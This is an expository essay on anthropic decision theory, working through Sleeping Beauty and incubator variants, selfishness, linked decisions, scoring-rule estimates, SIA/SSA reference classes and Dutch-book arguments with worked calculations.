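Averaging makes sense for Beauty in some cases, even if it can seem a strange way to care about people. Suppose she takes her winnings and losses as chocolate, eats whatever she gets immediately, and a week later values only what she remembers. If the coin landed tails, the drug has erased her memory of Monday's chocolate. She therefore remembers the result of one purchase whichever way the coin fell, and has no reason to count the tails result twice. Averaging may also suit a mind running on several computers in perfect step. Such a mind could never detect an extra computer, so it is at least unclear that it should pay to have one switched on during a pleasant hour.

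In the standard Sleeping Beauty problem, anthropic diachronic consistency is enough to establish all of these prices, because Beauty can work them out on Sunday and should stick to them. The incubator versions also require the principle of irrelevant outside details.

The calculation extends easily to other coins and other numbers of copies. If tails has probability p and produces N copies, while heads produces one, an agent who adds should pay up to

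Np / (Np + 1 − p),

and one who averages over the copies should pay up to p. With a fair coin and 99 copies on tails, the limits are 99 pence and 50 pence. The larger figure matches an SIA reasoner's credence in tails, and the smaller one matches the credence of an SSA reasoner whose reference class contains only the copies. So agents with the same prior and the same evidence can bet like thirders or like halfers, depending on what they value.

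### Two kinds of selfishness

A selfish agent cares only about the profit on her own coupon. Armstrong's original answer was that she should pay up to £1/2. If she buys, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. Her copy also buys on tails, but she doesn't value the copy's profit. The averaging agent has the same utilities, so by the principle of irrelevant inside details the two should pay the same price.

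Beluga (a pseudonym) disputed this in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, arguing for £2/3. Beluga imagines one gnome in each of two cells before the coin toss. If a human appears in its cell, a gnome adopts her goals and advises her. A given gnome has a half chance of seeing a human on heads, when only one cell receives one, and is certain to see one on tails. The gnome's own existence never depended on the coin, so if it sees a human, it should give tails a probability of 2/3 by ordinary conditioning. It advises its selfish human to pay up to £2/3. She has the same goals as the gnome and knows nothing that the gnome doesn't, so it is hard to see why she should ignore the advice.

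The 2017 version of ADT allows for both answers by distinguishing two kinds of selfishness. Suppose the machine can make two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who have identical minds but different bodies. On tails it makes both, and on heads it makes one of them, with equal chances. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares about one particular body, so if the machine makes only Snow White, nothing in that world matters to her. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, so if the machine makes only Snow White, she counts Snow White's losses as her own.

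The table gives the value to Beauty of a policy on which everybody buys at £x.

| World | Prior | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 0.5 − 0.75x | 0.5 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The two columns differ only in the world where Snow White exists alone. The physically selfish Beauty ignores the loss there, which removes half of the possible losses on heads from her calculation, so she can afford to pay more. Both calculations use the same priors and assume that either everybody buys or nobody does.

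The everyday idea of selfishness doesn't settle which column is right, because a person normally has one body and one mind, and she would look after the same future self under either version. The versions lead to different choices only in cases such as a teleporter that scans a traveller, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish traveller would step in willingly, while a physically selfish one might well refuse. Both attitudes extend everyday selfishness to cases it was never meant to cover, and ADT takes as given whichever one the agent has.

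Psychological selfishness faces a problem, however, when an agent learns her room number. Suppose Beauty may hear that she is in Room 1, and if she does, she can buy a coupon for £y that pays £1 on *heads*. Before hearing anything, she considers a plan to buy it. On heads, the only copy is in Room 1 and gains 1 − y. On tails, only one of the two copies is in Room 1 and loses y, so the average loss is y/2. The plan's expected value is 0.5(1 − y) − 0.25y, so she would commit to paying up to £2/3.

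Once she hears "Room 1", she stops averaging over both rooms, because she now knows which copy's money is hers. The coupon is then worth 0.5(1 − y) − 0.5y to her, and she will pay no more than £1/2. Other people can exploit this predictable change of mind unless she binds herself in advance, even if the news changed what she wants as well as what she knows. A physically selfish Beauty avoids the problem here. Her plan is worth 0.25(1 − y) − 0.25y, which gives a limit of £1/2 both before and after she hears the number.

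### Worlds without the agent

The gnomes also show that an agent's preferences about worlds where she doesn't exist can matter even if she isn't selfish. Beluga noticed that the gnomes seem to give utilitarians bad advice. If a gnome gives tails a probability of 2/3 and then counts two profits on tails, it tells a human who adds up everyone's welfare to pay up to £4/5, and one who averages it to pay up to £2/3. Both figures are higher than the ADT prices, and Beluga traced the mistake to the same source as the "yea" answer in Psy-Kosh's problem.

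A commenter called lackofcheese explained where the extra pence come from. A gnome that adopts a human's goals only when she appears in its cell is indifferent to everything if the cell stays empty. On heads, one of the two gnomes has an empty cell, so it ignores the fact that the human in the other cell loses the price of her coupon. A gnome that cares about the total whether or not anybody appears in its cell counts that loss, and before the toss it recommends a limit of £2/3.

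So £4/5 is the correct price for someone who adds up everybody's welfare, but only in worlds where she herself exists. Her expected gain from a policy of buying is

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.25x.

Lackofcheese's calculations give these limits:

| What the agent does with the humans' gains | She cares about worlds without her | She is indifferent to worlds without her |
|---|---|---|
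| Adds them | £2/3 | £4/5 |
| Averages them | £1/2 | £2/3 |

The physically selfish Beauty pays the same as the averager in the right-hand column, and the psychologically selfish Beauty pays the same as the averager in the left-hand column. "Total utilitarian" and "selfish" are therefore incomplete descriptions of what an agent wants, because each omits something that affects the price. People who argue about the right price can easily be disagreeing about what the description omits.

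Copies may also be rivals. In the variant Sleeping Anti-Beauty, the two copies on tails hate each other, so each counts the other's gain as an equal loss. If both buy the coupon, their gains cancel out. On heads she has no rival and loses the price x. She therefore refuses to pay anything for the coupon and acts as if she were certain of heads, although her prior for heads is still 1/2. An equal mixture of Anti-Beauty's preferences and those of an agent who adds the copies' gains together gives the preferences of the psychologically selfish Beauty, because the average of −0.5x and 1 − 1.5x is 0.5 − x.

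### Linkings

All these prices assume that the copies buy or refuse together. If an agent with a single cause ignored the other copy and counted only the profit on her own coupon, she would pay at most £1/2. ADT therefore needs an account of when an agent may treat two purchases as one decision.

Armstrong defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they can reach. If each agent can buy or refuse, there are four joint decisions, and the linking "we decide alike" rules out two of them. A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent who follows ADT looks for the self-confirming linkings between her decision and other agents' decisions. She then maximizes expected utility using the prior probabilities, as if she controlled all the linked decisions at once.

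The twins' dilemma shows why belief in a linking needs this check. If both twins believe that they decide alike, both cooperate, which makes their belief true.

Now suppose they both believe "we decide oppositely". Each thinks that if she cooperates, her twin will defect and leave her with nothing, and that if she defects, her twin will cooperate and she will get $1,001,000. So they both defect, which makes their belief false. An agent who can follow this reasoning in advance should not rely on such a belief.

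Two agents' decisions can match without being linked. If Beauty and a stranger each find a £20 note, both will pick it up. But the stranger would still take his if Beauty left hers, so she can't treat his choice as part of her own. An agent can even break a match by relying on it. Two twins might be identical except that one takes their similarity into account when deciding and the other reasons causally. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would defect if neither used the similarity. But the first twin uses it and cooperates, while the causal twin still defects.

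The definition has a gap, because a pessimistic linking can also confirm itself. If both twins are convinced that "we both defect" is the only possible result, they will defect and be right. Requiring self-confirmation rules out beliefs that undermine themselves, but it doesn't select the best of the remaining ones. This matters less for exact copies, because "we decide alike" is true whatever they believe, and both can see that it allows them to cooperate.

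In ADT, linked decisions serve some of the same purpose as the reference class in SSA. However, the agent doesn't have to choose who belongs to the relevant group, because it consists of the agents whose decisions are linked to hers. People in the corridor who have nothing to decide aren't in the group, but their welfare may still affect her choice if she cares about them.

### Agents who are not quite identical

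Self-confirming linkings can also connect agents who differ slightly. In Armstrong's example, agents face the coupon problem, and each may value the coupon at 5 pence extra. Suppose the agents share a single cause, and that on tails one is plain and the other keen. The keen agent gets 5 pence worth of private pleasure from buying, whichever way the coin fell, and the plain agent doesn't care about that pleasure. Both still assign heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each.

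If they believe that they decide alike, the plain agent values buying at 1 − 1.5x and the keen one at 1.05 − 1.5x. If each considers only her own coupon, the values are 0.5 − x and 0.55 − x. At three prices, this gives:

| Price | Plain agent, if linked | Keen agent, if linked | Plain agent, if unlinked | Keen agent, if unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.60 | +£0.10, buys | +£0.15, buys | −£0.10, refuses | −£0.05, refuses |
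| £0.68 | −£0.02, refuses | +£0.03, buys | −£0.18, refuses | −£0.13, refuses |
| £0.75 | −£0.125, refuses | −£0.075, refuses | −£0.25, refuses | −£0.20, refuses |

At 60 pence, both copies buy if they believe their decisions are linked, and this makes the belief true. If they didn't believe it, both would refuse, and the cause would miss an average gain of 10 pence. At 75 pence, they refuse whether or not they believe it.

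The linking fails at prices between about 67 and 70 pence. If the agents believe they will decide alike, the keen one buys and the plain one refuses, so the belief is false. They have to treat their decisions as separate, and then both refuse, so they decide alike only because neither assumed they would.

Larger differences in preferences break the linking over a wider range of prices. If a psychologically selfish agent is paired with one who works for a cause, they disagree at every price between 50 and 67 pence, even if both follow ADT and assume they are linked. Agents who share a decision theory are therefore linked only if their preferences also lead them to the same choice once they take the linking into account.

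In the coupon example, the plain and keen agents can coordinate at 60 pence because buying is the best linked decision for both. But agents with different aims may have several joint plans that would benefit them all, and each may prefer a different one. Suppose one plan gives Beauty £3 and Snow White £1, another gives Beauty £1 and Snow White £3, and acting separately gives them nothing. Both women want to coordinate, but agreeing to follow the same plan does not determine which one. As Armstrong admits, agents who are not identical must first agree how to divide the gains, and ADT has no rule for this. Exact copies in the same position do not have this problem, because neither has any feature that could justify a larger share.

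Armstrong also leaves open what to do when a linking is only probable. This is usually the case outside thought experiments, where an agent may think that somebody reasons much as she does but be unable to prove it. A natural extension is to treat uncertainty about the linking like any other uncertainty. In the 60-pence case, suppose the plain agent gives probability q to the other agent's decision being linked to hers, and otherwise takes it as fixed whatever she does. Buying is then worth −0.10 + 0.20q more to her than refusing, so she should buy if q is above 1/2.

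q is hard to find because whether two similar agents decide alike can depend on how likely each thinks it is that they will. At 60 pence, if both put q at 0.6, they both buy. If both put it at 0.4, the plain agent refuses but the keen one still buys, because her extra 5 pence makes buying worthwhile. If both put it at 0.2, they both refuse. An agent therefore cannot estimate q without considering the other agent's own estimate of it, which partly determines the other agent's choice.

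## Estimates as linked choices, and the effect of the reference class

ADT determines what an agent should pay for a coupon. When Armstrong presented it, people often asked what we should really expect to see when we look at the stars through a telescope. He thinks that question is incoherent as it stands, but admits that saying so doesn't quite answer it. So in *Anthropics and Fermi* he asks each agent for a numerical estimate and scores it.

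His example is the claim that the agent's galaxy contains an alien civilization. She names a number p, and her reward is −(1 − p)² if the civilization exists and −p² if it doesn't. If she has no copies, the best p is her ordinary probability for the claim, because the scoring rule is proper. If she has copies, her one choice produces several scores, and the best p depends on how she combines them.

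### The best number for a group

Each world w in an arbitrary set of possible worlds has prior probability P(w). It contains L agents whose estimates are linked and N other observers whose estimates are not, and L and N may differ from world to world. The linked agents all give p as their estimate of some claim.

Every way of combining the scores considered here amounts to giving each world a weight. Let A be the total weight of the worlds where the claim is true, and B the total weight of the worlds where it is false. An agent who wants the smallest expected penalty has to minimize

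A(1 − p)² + Bp² = (A + B) × (p − A/(A + B))² + AB/(A + B).

Only the squared term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p = A/(A + B). So the best estimate is the share of the total weight that lies in worlds where the claim is true.

This result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic score as well as squared error. If the agent divides every weight by A + B, the weights add up to 1 and behave like probabilities, and the best report under any such rule is the probability itself. The weights have to start from the prior, because a credence that already favoured worlds with many copies would count those copies twice.

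### Adding the scores

If an agent regards her copies as separate people and wants as many of them as possible to be as nearly right as possible, she adds up their scores. World w contains L penalties of the same size, so its weight is P(w) × L. For tails in the incubator, A is 1/2 × 2 = 1 and B is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so her best estimate is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Outsiders make no difference to this answer. Suppose that ten people in the corridor also make estimates, and that each has a penalty of 0.2 whichever way the coin fell. They add 2 to the total in both worlds, and the expected total penalty is

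(1 − p)² + 0.5p² + 2.

If the linked agents say 2/3, this comes to about 2.333, and if they say 1/2, it comes to 2.375. Without the ten outsiders, the figures would be 0.333 and 0.375. The gap is the same, so 2/3 is still better. If there were more outsiders on tails than on heads, their total would differ between the two worlds, but it still wouldn't depend on p.

Armstrong calls this the decision-theory version of SIA's indifference to reference classes. The weights also match, because an SIA reasoner ends up multiplying each world's prior by the number of agents in her situation. They match only if the sum includes every linked score, just as SIA's reference class has to contain every situation the agent might be in.

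### Averaging and dilution

Armstrong's other option is to treat duplication like probability. If an agent has one copy, and only one of the two will find aliens, that could count the same as one person having a half chance of finding them. A person with two possible futures doesn't matter twice as much as a person with one, so on this view a world's score is the average of the scores in it. The agent then has to decide whose scores to include in the average.

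If she includes everybody in world w, the linked agents supply L of the L + N scores, and the world's weight is P(w) × L/(L + N). The outsiders' penalties are still a constant, as they were in the sum, but the outsiders now also increase the number she divides by. Only the number of outsiders affects the weight, so the accuracy of their estimates doesn't matter. They needn't even make estimates, since someone who names no number can be given a fixed score of zero.

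This effect is dilution. A world with more unlinked observers for each linked one counts less when the linked agents choose their answer, because their answer moves that world's average less. An SSA reasoner who includes everybody in her reference class arrives at the same weights. She multiplies the prior of world w by L/(L + N), the chance that a person picked at random from that world is one of the linked agents.

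If the agent averages over only the linked agents, the fraction becomes L/L, which is 1, so every world with at least one linked agent keeps its prior as its weight. A world with no linked agents has no linked score to average, so it drops out.

| How the agent combines the scores | Weight of world w | View with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | P(w) × L | SIA |
| Averages them over everybody | P(w) × L/(L + N) | SSA with a wide reference class |
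| Averages them over linked agents only | P(w) if L is at least 1, otherwise 0 | SSA with the narrowest reference class |

The weights also cover claims about the agent's own position, which can be true for one copy and false for another. If a claim is true for k of the L linked agents in a world, a fraction k/L of that world's weight goes into A and the rest into B. "I am in Room 1" is true for the only agent on heads and for one of the two on tails. Adding the copies' scores gives A = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and B = 1/2, so the best estimate is 2/3. Averaging them instead gives an estimate of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. These are the thirder's and the halfer's credences that it is Monday. ADT doesn't use self-locating beliefs, but once an agent who follows it has decided how to combine the scores, she can still produce the numbers that other people would call her self-locating beliefs.

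Dilution can pull an estimate in either direction, as two examples show. In the first, there is one linked agent on heads and two on tails, with the same number N of outsiders either way. An agent who averages over everybody should give tails

[2/(2 + N)] / [2/(2 + N) + 1/(1 + N)] = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N).

This number is 1/2 with no outsiders, 4/7 with one and 11/17 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. It equals the credence in tails of the SSA reasoner who counts the people in the corridor, though here it comes from choosing a number for its score.

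In the second example, two worlds are equally likely and each contains one linked agent. The small world has 9 outsiders and the large one has 999. If the agent averages the scores over everybody in a world, the small world gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 and the large one gets 1/2 × 1/1,000. The ratio is 100 to 1, so her best estimate of the probability of the large world is 1/101. If she adds the scores instead, each world contains one score she can influence, so her best estimate is 1/2.

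| Case | Adding | Averaging over everybody | Averaging over linked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, no outsiders | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails, 1 outsider | 2/3 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
| Tails, 10 outsiders | 2/3 | 11/17 | 1/2 |
| Large world, 999 outsiders against 9 | 1/2 | 1/101 | 1/2 |

In the scoring argument, the agent answers 1/101 without any evidence that the world is small. Her number is low only because her answer has little effect on the average in a large world. If she wrongly rules out the large world, her penalty of 1 raises the average there by a thousandth, whereas wrongly ruling out the small world raises the average there by a tenth. She therefore guards against the second mistake, whose effect is a hundred times as large. An SSA reasoner who answers 1/101 does claim to have evidence, because she thinks she would be less likely to find herself in this position if the world were large.

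Outsiders bring the averager's answer closer to the adder's in the first example but move it farther away in the second, because their effect depends on how the linked agents' *share* of the population differs between worlds. If N is large and the same in every world, the share is nearly proportional to L, so averaging comes close to adding. If a million more outsiders joined each world in the second example, the averaged estimate for the large world would rise back to just under 1/2. If outsiders were always twice as numerous on tails as on heads in the first example, the linked share would be the same in both worlds and the estimate would stay at 1/2 however many outsiders there were.

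### An altruist who averages

The same fraction appears in the coupon problem. An agent who averages welfare over the copies alone pays up to £1/2 for a coupon that pays £1 on tails. In the 2017 paper, Armstrong then lets her care about Ω other people as well, none of whom can buy a coupon. If the copies buy at £x, average welfare on tails rises by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω), and on heads it falls by x/(1 + Ω). The two worlds are equally likely, so her highest price is the one that makes these amounts equal:

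x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

This is the averaged estimate of tails from the first example, with Ω in place of N. She pays up to 50 pence if there are no outsiders, about 57 pence if there is one and about 65 if there are ten. As Ω grows, her limit approaches the 67 pence that an agent who adds welfare would pay with any number of outsiders.

The scoring rule explains this agreement. If an agent raises her estimate slightly, from p to p + d, her score rises by about 2d(1 − p) if the claim is true and falls by about 2dp if it is false. She would gain or lose the same amounts by buying 2d coupons at a price of p. Raising an estimate from zero is therefore like buying a few coupons at every price along the way, and she should stop at the price where she would stop buying. If she combines scores the same way she combines welfare, her estimate will be the highest price she would pay for a coupon.

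Armstrong concludes that a paradox about SSA closely resembles a familiar difficulty with average utilitarianism. An SSA reasoner's probabilities change with her reference class, much as an average utilitarian's decisions change with the population she cares about. In the second example, the averaging altruist would pay only about a penny for a coupon worth £1 in the large world. This makes sense for her, because a pound for one person in a thousand raises average welfare by a tenth of a penny, while a pound for one person in ten raises it by ten pence. It is harder to see why the number of strangers in each world should affect the estimate of someone who only wants to know which world she is in.

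### Total and average inaccuracy

Kierland and Monton (2003) had already found the split between adding and averaging, without using a theory of linked decisions, in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*. They start from the claim that an agent should minimize the expected inaccuracy of her credences, measured by Brier's squared distance from the truth. They treat a credence as an estimate, not a guess. It makes no sense to guess that somebody has 3.5 children, but 3.5 can be a good estimate because an estimate only has to be close.

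Usually it doesn't matter whether an agent minimizes total or average inaccuracy. In one of their examples, Alice holds an opinion during two periods about a coin that lands heads two times in three. She does best by giving heads 2/3 on both occasions, whether she adds or averages. She has two opinions however the coin lands, so L is the same in both worlds. Sleeping Beauty has one opinion on heads and two on tails, and the two aims come apart:

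| Beauty's credence in heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 (about 0.278) |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

A credence of 1/3 minimizes the total expected inaccuracy, and a credence of 1/2 minimizes the average. Kierland and Monton don't discuss linking, but their result depends on it, since they use the same credence at both tails wakings and vary the two together.

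In favor of using total inaccuracy, they suggest that Beauty should care about being wrong at every time when she has an opinion, and there are two such times if the coin lands tails. In favor of using average inaccuracy, they suggest that she should care only about the opinion she holds now. She doesn't know which waking this is, so her best guess at the inaccuracy of her present opinion is the average over the wakings it might be. They find neither argument conclusive and accept both 1/3 and 1/2 as permissible answers for people with different aims.

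Kierland and Monton are stricter about a variant called Duplicating Beauty, in which God tosses a fair coin at midnight and on tails creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth. The arithmetic is the same, but the second credence now belongs to someone else. They argue that an agent who wants accurate beliefs shouldn't make her own less accurate for the sake of other people's, so Beauty should average rather than add, and answer 1/2. They also worry that adding leads to extreme credences. With 999 duplicates on tails, an agent who adds gives heads 1/1,000. If she also allows some small chance that the whole world splits into a billion duplicates every second, her credence in that hypothesis will keep rising until it is close to 1.

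The incubator resembles Duplicating Beauty more than the original problem, because the machine makes two people. So by Kierland and Monton's standard, an agent in one of the rooms should give tails 1/2, while Armstrong's scoring argument also allows 2/3. The difference shows in Kierland and Monton's final example, where Beauty and any duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to the inaccuracy of their credence in heads, and Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible. They agree that on Sunday she has a reason to choose 1/3 for Monday, but they call it an ethical reason that happens to conflict with her epistemic aim. Armstrong's set-up has no separate epistemic aim, since an agent has only her prior, the linked scores and her way of combining them.

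### Scores in place of updating

Armstrong argues that an agent can still learn if its estimates are just acts with scores attached. He cites Wei Dai, who used a logarithmic score to show that an updateless agent can behave like an updating one. The demonstration appears to be the example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* where an algorithm predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls.

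This works because of the weights. The algorithm needs a number for every possible history, such as "one ball drawn, and it was red". That number affects its score only in the orders of drawing that begin with a red ball, because in the other orders the algorithm never makes a prediction after that history. Among the orders that begin with red, the next ball is red in four cases out of nine, so the best number is 4/9.

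For a given history, L is the number of times the algorithm receives that history as input in a given world. In the urn case, L is always 0 or 1, so multiplying the prior by L removes the worlds where the history never occurs and leaves the others in their old proportions, just as Bayesian conditioning does. Averaging over the linked estimates has the same effect. An agent has to choose between adding and averaging only if the same input can occur more than once in a single world, as when a machine makes copies or a drug erases a memory.

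The algorithm could find these numbers by brute force. Dai suggests that it might generate random maps from histories to predictions, calculate each map's average score over all possible orders, and keep a good one. With logarithms to base 2, predicting 1/2 before every draw scores a total of −10. The best map scores about −7.98 whatever the order, because there are 252 possible sequences of five red and five white balls, and the probabilities it gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252.

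### Choosing whose scores to average

An agent who averages still has to choose between including everybody and including only the linked agents. Armstrong argues that decision theory offers a natural reference class, which standard SSA lacks, in the class of all linked estimates. An agent would then include chimpanzees and Neanderthals in the average only if their estimates vary with hers, and would not have to settle separately whether they belong, though it isn't always clear whose estimates are linked.

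The narrow average corresponds to a general rule of belief. Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* reports that Briggs extended Kierland and Monton's result to all problems of this kind. Minimizing expected total inaccuracy leads to a "Thirder Rule", and minimizing the average leads to a "Halfer Rule". Under the Halfer Rule, an agent works out what her evidence implies about the world, leaving aside her own position in it, and conditions her prior on that. Every world that contains somebody with her evidence keeps its prior as its weight, and the other worlds get zero weight.

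Suppose that Beauty learns it is Monday. She wakes on Monday whichever way the coin fell, so under the Halfer Rule she stays at 1/2. Kierland and Monton give the same answer, as do the people Builes calls "double halfers", who answer 1/2 both before and after the news. The ordinary halfer instead moves to 2/3 for heads, which is a case of dilution. Once Beauty knows the day, her Tuesday self has different evidence and may name a different number. If Beauty still includes the Tuesday waking in the average, it counts as an outsider on tails, and tails loses half of its weight. If she leaves it out, tails keeps its full weight.

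So the narrow average avoids the result that many people dislike most about the halfer's position. But it has trouble with one of Kierland and Monton's own variants, in which Beauty will wear blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, and doesn't know which comes first. They use the case to show that the puzzle doesn't depend on identical experiences, and they say that the colours change nothing essential.

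But suppose she wakes in blue and averages only over wakings with the same evidence as hers. On tails, one waking is certain to be in blue. On heads she wakes only on Monday, so there is a 1/2 chance that she never wakes in blue, and the average excludes those worlds. This leaves tails with a weight of 1/2 and heads with 1/4, so her estimate of tails rises to 2/3. Waking in red would also have raised it to 2/3. She could therefore predict on Sunday that looking at her sleeve would change her answer, although the colour has nothing to do with the coin.

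Her best estimates of tails under the three methods are as follows:

| What Beauty has learned | Adding | Averaging over all wakings | Averaging over wakings with her evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Her pyjamas are blue | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The middle column contains the numbers Beauty would choose on Sunday if she wanted the best average over all her wakings. She would not want to change them later, and the pyjamas don't affect them, but she has to accept 1/3 for tails on Monday. In the right-hand column, she avoids that figure by narrowing the reference class as she learns more, but the pyjamas then change her estimate. Adding avoids both results here, although someone who adds must still accept Kierland and Monton's figure of 1/1,000 for the coin with 999 duplicates.

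Armstrong describes the same instability in his 2021 post, with one person on heads and 99 on tails. While the 99 are exactly alike, an agent who averages over people with her experiences gives heads 1/2. Once each person has observed something complicated, such as a pattern of dust on the wall, hardly any two are alike. On tails there were 99 chances for somebody to see exactly what the agent saw, and on heads only one, so her estimate for heads drops to about 1/100. Armstrong therefore calls this way of forming probabilities inconsistent, which counts against the narrow class as a guide to belief. An agent can avoid the problem by fixing in advance whose scores she will average, but she then has to justify her choice of group.

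Even when every estimate is linked, the size of the group can matter. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* considers what happens if Beauty goes through the experiment more than once. If there are two runs with separate coins, and she can't tell at any waking which run she is in, all her wakings are linked. Each time she wakes, she estimates whether the coin in the current run fell heads. If the first coin falls heads and the second tails, she wakes three times, once after heads and twice after tails.

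If she adds all the penalties, her best estimate for heads is 1/3, as it is with a single run. If she averages within each run first and then across the two, it is 1/2. But if she averages over all the linked estimates together, she has to consider four equally likely worlds. When both coins fall heads, all of her wakings follow heads. When the coins differ, which happens in two of the four worlds, a third of them do, and when both fall tails none do. Her best estimate is

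1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12.

With more runs, this figure falls towards 1/3 because the total number of wakings varies less relative to its size. An averager who uses the class of all linked estimates is therefore a halfer if the researchers run the experiment once and nearly a thirder if they run it a thousand times, even though no coin affects another.

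## Counting copies in the belief or in the decision

An agent who follows ADT assigns no credence to being any particular copy, but she could keep ordinary self-locating beliefs and still pay the same prices. A thirder who follows CDT counts the second tails purchase in her credence, while a halfer who follows EDT counts it in her choice. The usual test for such combinations is whether they recommend the policy that is best *ex ante*, meaning as judged before the toss, across all possible outcomes.

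### Four prices for one coupon

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin fell tails, and that she adds up the gains from all her wakings. Two accounts of belief and two theories of choice give four ways to work out her highest price:

- A halfer who follows CDT expects to gain 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, so she pays up to £1/2.
- A thirder who follows CDT expects (2/3)(1 − x) − (1/3)x = 2/3 − x, so she pays up to £2/3.
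- A halfer who follows EDT expects 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x, so she also pays up to £2/3.
- A thirder who follows EDT expects (2/3) × 2(1 − x) − (1/3)x = 4/3 − (5/3)x, so she pays up to £4/5.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| EDT | £2/3 | £4/5 |

The highest price worth paying, as judged in advance, is £2/3, which is also ADT's answer. A halfer who uses CDT leaves the second coupon out of her calculation, so she refuses to pay 60 pence and misses an average gain of 10 pence.

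The thirder with EDT counts it twice. At 75 pence she expects to gain about 8 pence, so she buys. In 1,000 runs, she loses 75 pence in each of about 500 heads-runs (£375 in all) and gains 50 pence in each of about 500 tails-runs (£250). Her net loss is £125, an average of 12.5 pence per run. She expects a gain because, at each of about 1,000 tails wakings, she credits her choice with the 50 pence that the whole run earns. That comes to £500, twice what she gains from the tails-runs.

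The error grows quickly with the number of copies. If tails produces N wakings, the right odds for a bet on tails are N to 1, but a thirder with EDT bets at N² to 1. With 99 wakings, she would pay up to 99.99 pence for the coupon instead of 99. An agent in the incubator could defend such a price by saying that she is indifferent to worlds without her, but Beauty can't, because she exists whichever way the coin falls.

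The two successful combinations also agree if Beauty wants the best average per waking. The thirder with CDT counts her own coupon as half of the average on tails, so she expects a gain of (2/3)(1 − x)/2 − (1/3)x and pays up to £0.50. The halfer with EDT expects a gain of 0.5 − x and also pays up to £0.50. So neither combination determines whether Beauty should add or average her gains across wakings.

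If the four Beauties wanted the lowest total penalty, each would give her highest price for the coupon as her estimate of tails, so they would name 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. The halfer with EDT would name 2/3 while believing 1/2. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason to state her credence only if each report receives one penalty, and she thinks hers receives two if the coin lands tails.

In a 2012 paper, Armstrong treated this as a question about responsibility for joint decisions. An agent can take responsibility for the whole result or only for her share of it. If the thirder with EDT claims only half of the tails gain, her price drops from £4/5 to £2/3, which is what a halfer who claims the whole gain would pay. When the copies' gains add up, claiming a share gives the same answer as holding the other copy's choice fixed. The two methods can differ when the result depends on the combination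 of choices, as in Psy-Kosh's problem, where a decider who claims her share says nay and a causal decider can only match the others.

### Bets that lose either way

Betting arguments about Sleeping Beauty depend on the same combinations. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. In *Beauty and the bets*, Hitchcock (2004) uses a Dutch book spread over several days to argue for a credence of 1/3 in heads.

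A simple book of this kind starts with a Sunday bet that wins Beauty £15 on tails and loses her £15 on heads. At each waking, she can make a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair. If she accepts them all, she loses £15 and wins £10 on heads, and on tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she is £5 down either way. A thirder who follows CDT declines the waking bet because she expects to lose £3.33 on it. A halfer who follows EDT also declines it, because she counts both £10 losses on tails and so expects to lose £5.

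A different Dutch book works against the thirder who follows EDT. On Sunday she bets 60 pence on heads at even odds. At each waking she buys the coupon for 75 pence. She loses 15 pence overall if the coin lands heads and 10 pence if it lands tails.

Briggs concluded in 2010 that the right credence for Beauty depends on one's decision theory, and that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential ones should be halfers. Briggs got the same result by scoring credences for accuracy, but also found a reason to prefer thirding that doesn't depend on bets or scores, which is that irrelevant details can change the Halfer Rule's answer, as the coloured pyjamas did, but not the Thirder Rule's.

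Even a thirder who uses CDT can lose for certain if the bookmaker chooses when to offer the bets. Suppose he sells her the coupon for 60 pence on Monday only, without telling her the day. She expects to gain, but she will have one coupon however the coin falls, so she loses 60 pence on heads and gains only 40 on tails. If she also bets 50 pence on heads at even odds on Sunday, she loses 10 pence either way. This seems a poor objection to thirding, because the bookmaker is using information that Beauty lacks. If she knew that he made offers only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer. The case does show that £2/3 is the right price only if the offer comes at every waking.

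The 2008 post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* says, citing Halpern, that thirders are vulnerable too. It also rejects a reply other philosophers have made to all of these arguments, that Beauty's betting odds can differ from her credence. The halfer who uses EDT relies on that reply, since she pays 67 pence for a coupon she thinks has an even chance of paying out.

Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, finds that a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her ex ante payout in "additive" games, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. In these games, each waking's choice earns its own payoff and the agent receives the sum. If world w has prior P(w) and contains L wakings, and act a earns v(w, a) at each of them, then the expected payout of always doing a is the sum of P(w) × L × v(w, a) over all worlds. A thirder's credence in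 w is proportional to P(w) × L, so when she considers only the payoff at her present waking, she ranks the acts in the same order. A halfer weights each world by P(w) without the factor L, so her ranking can differ.

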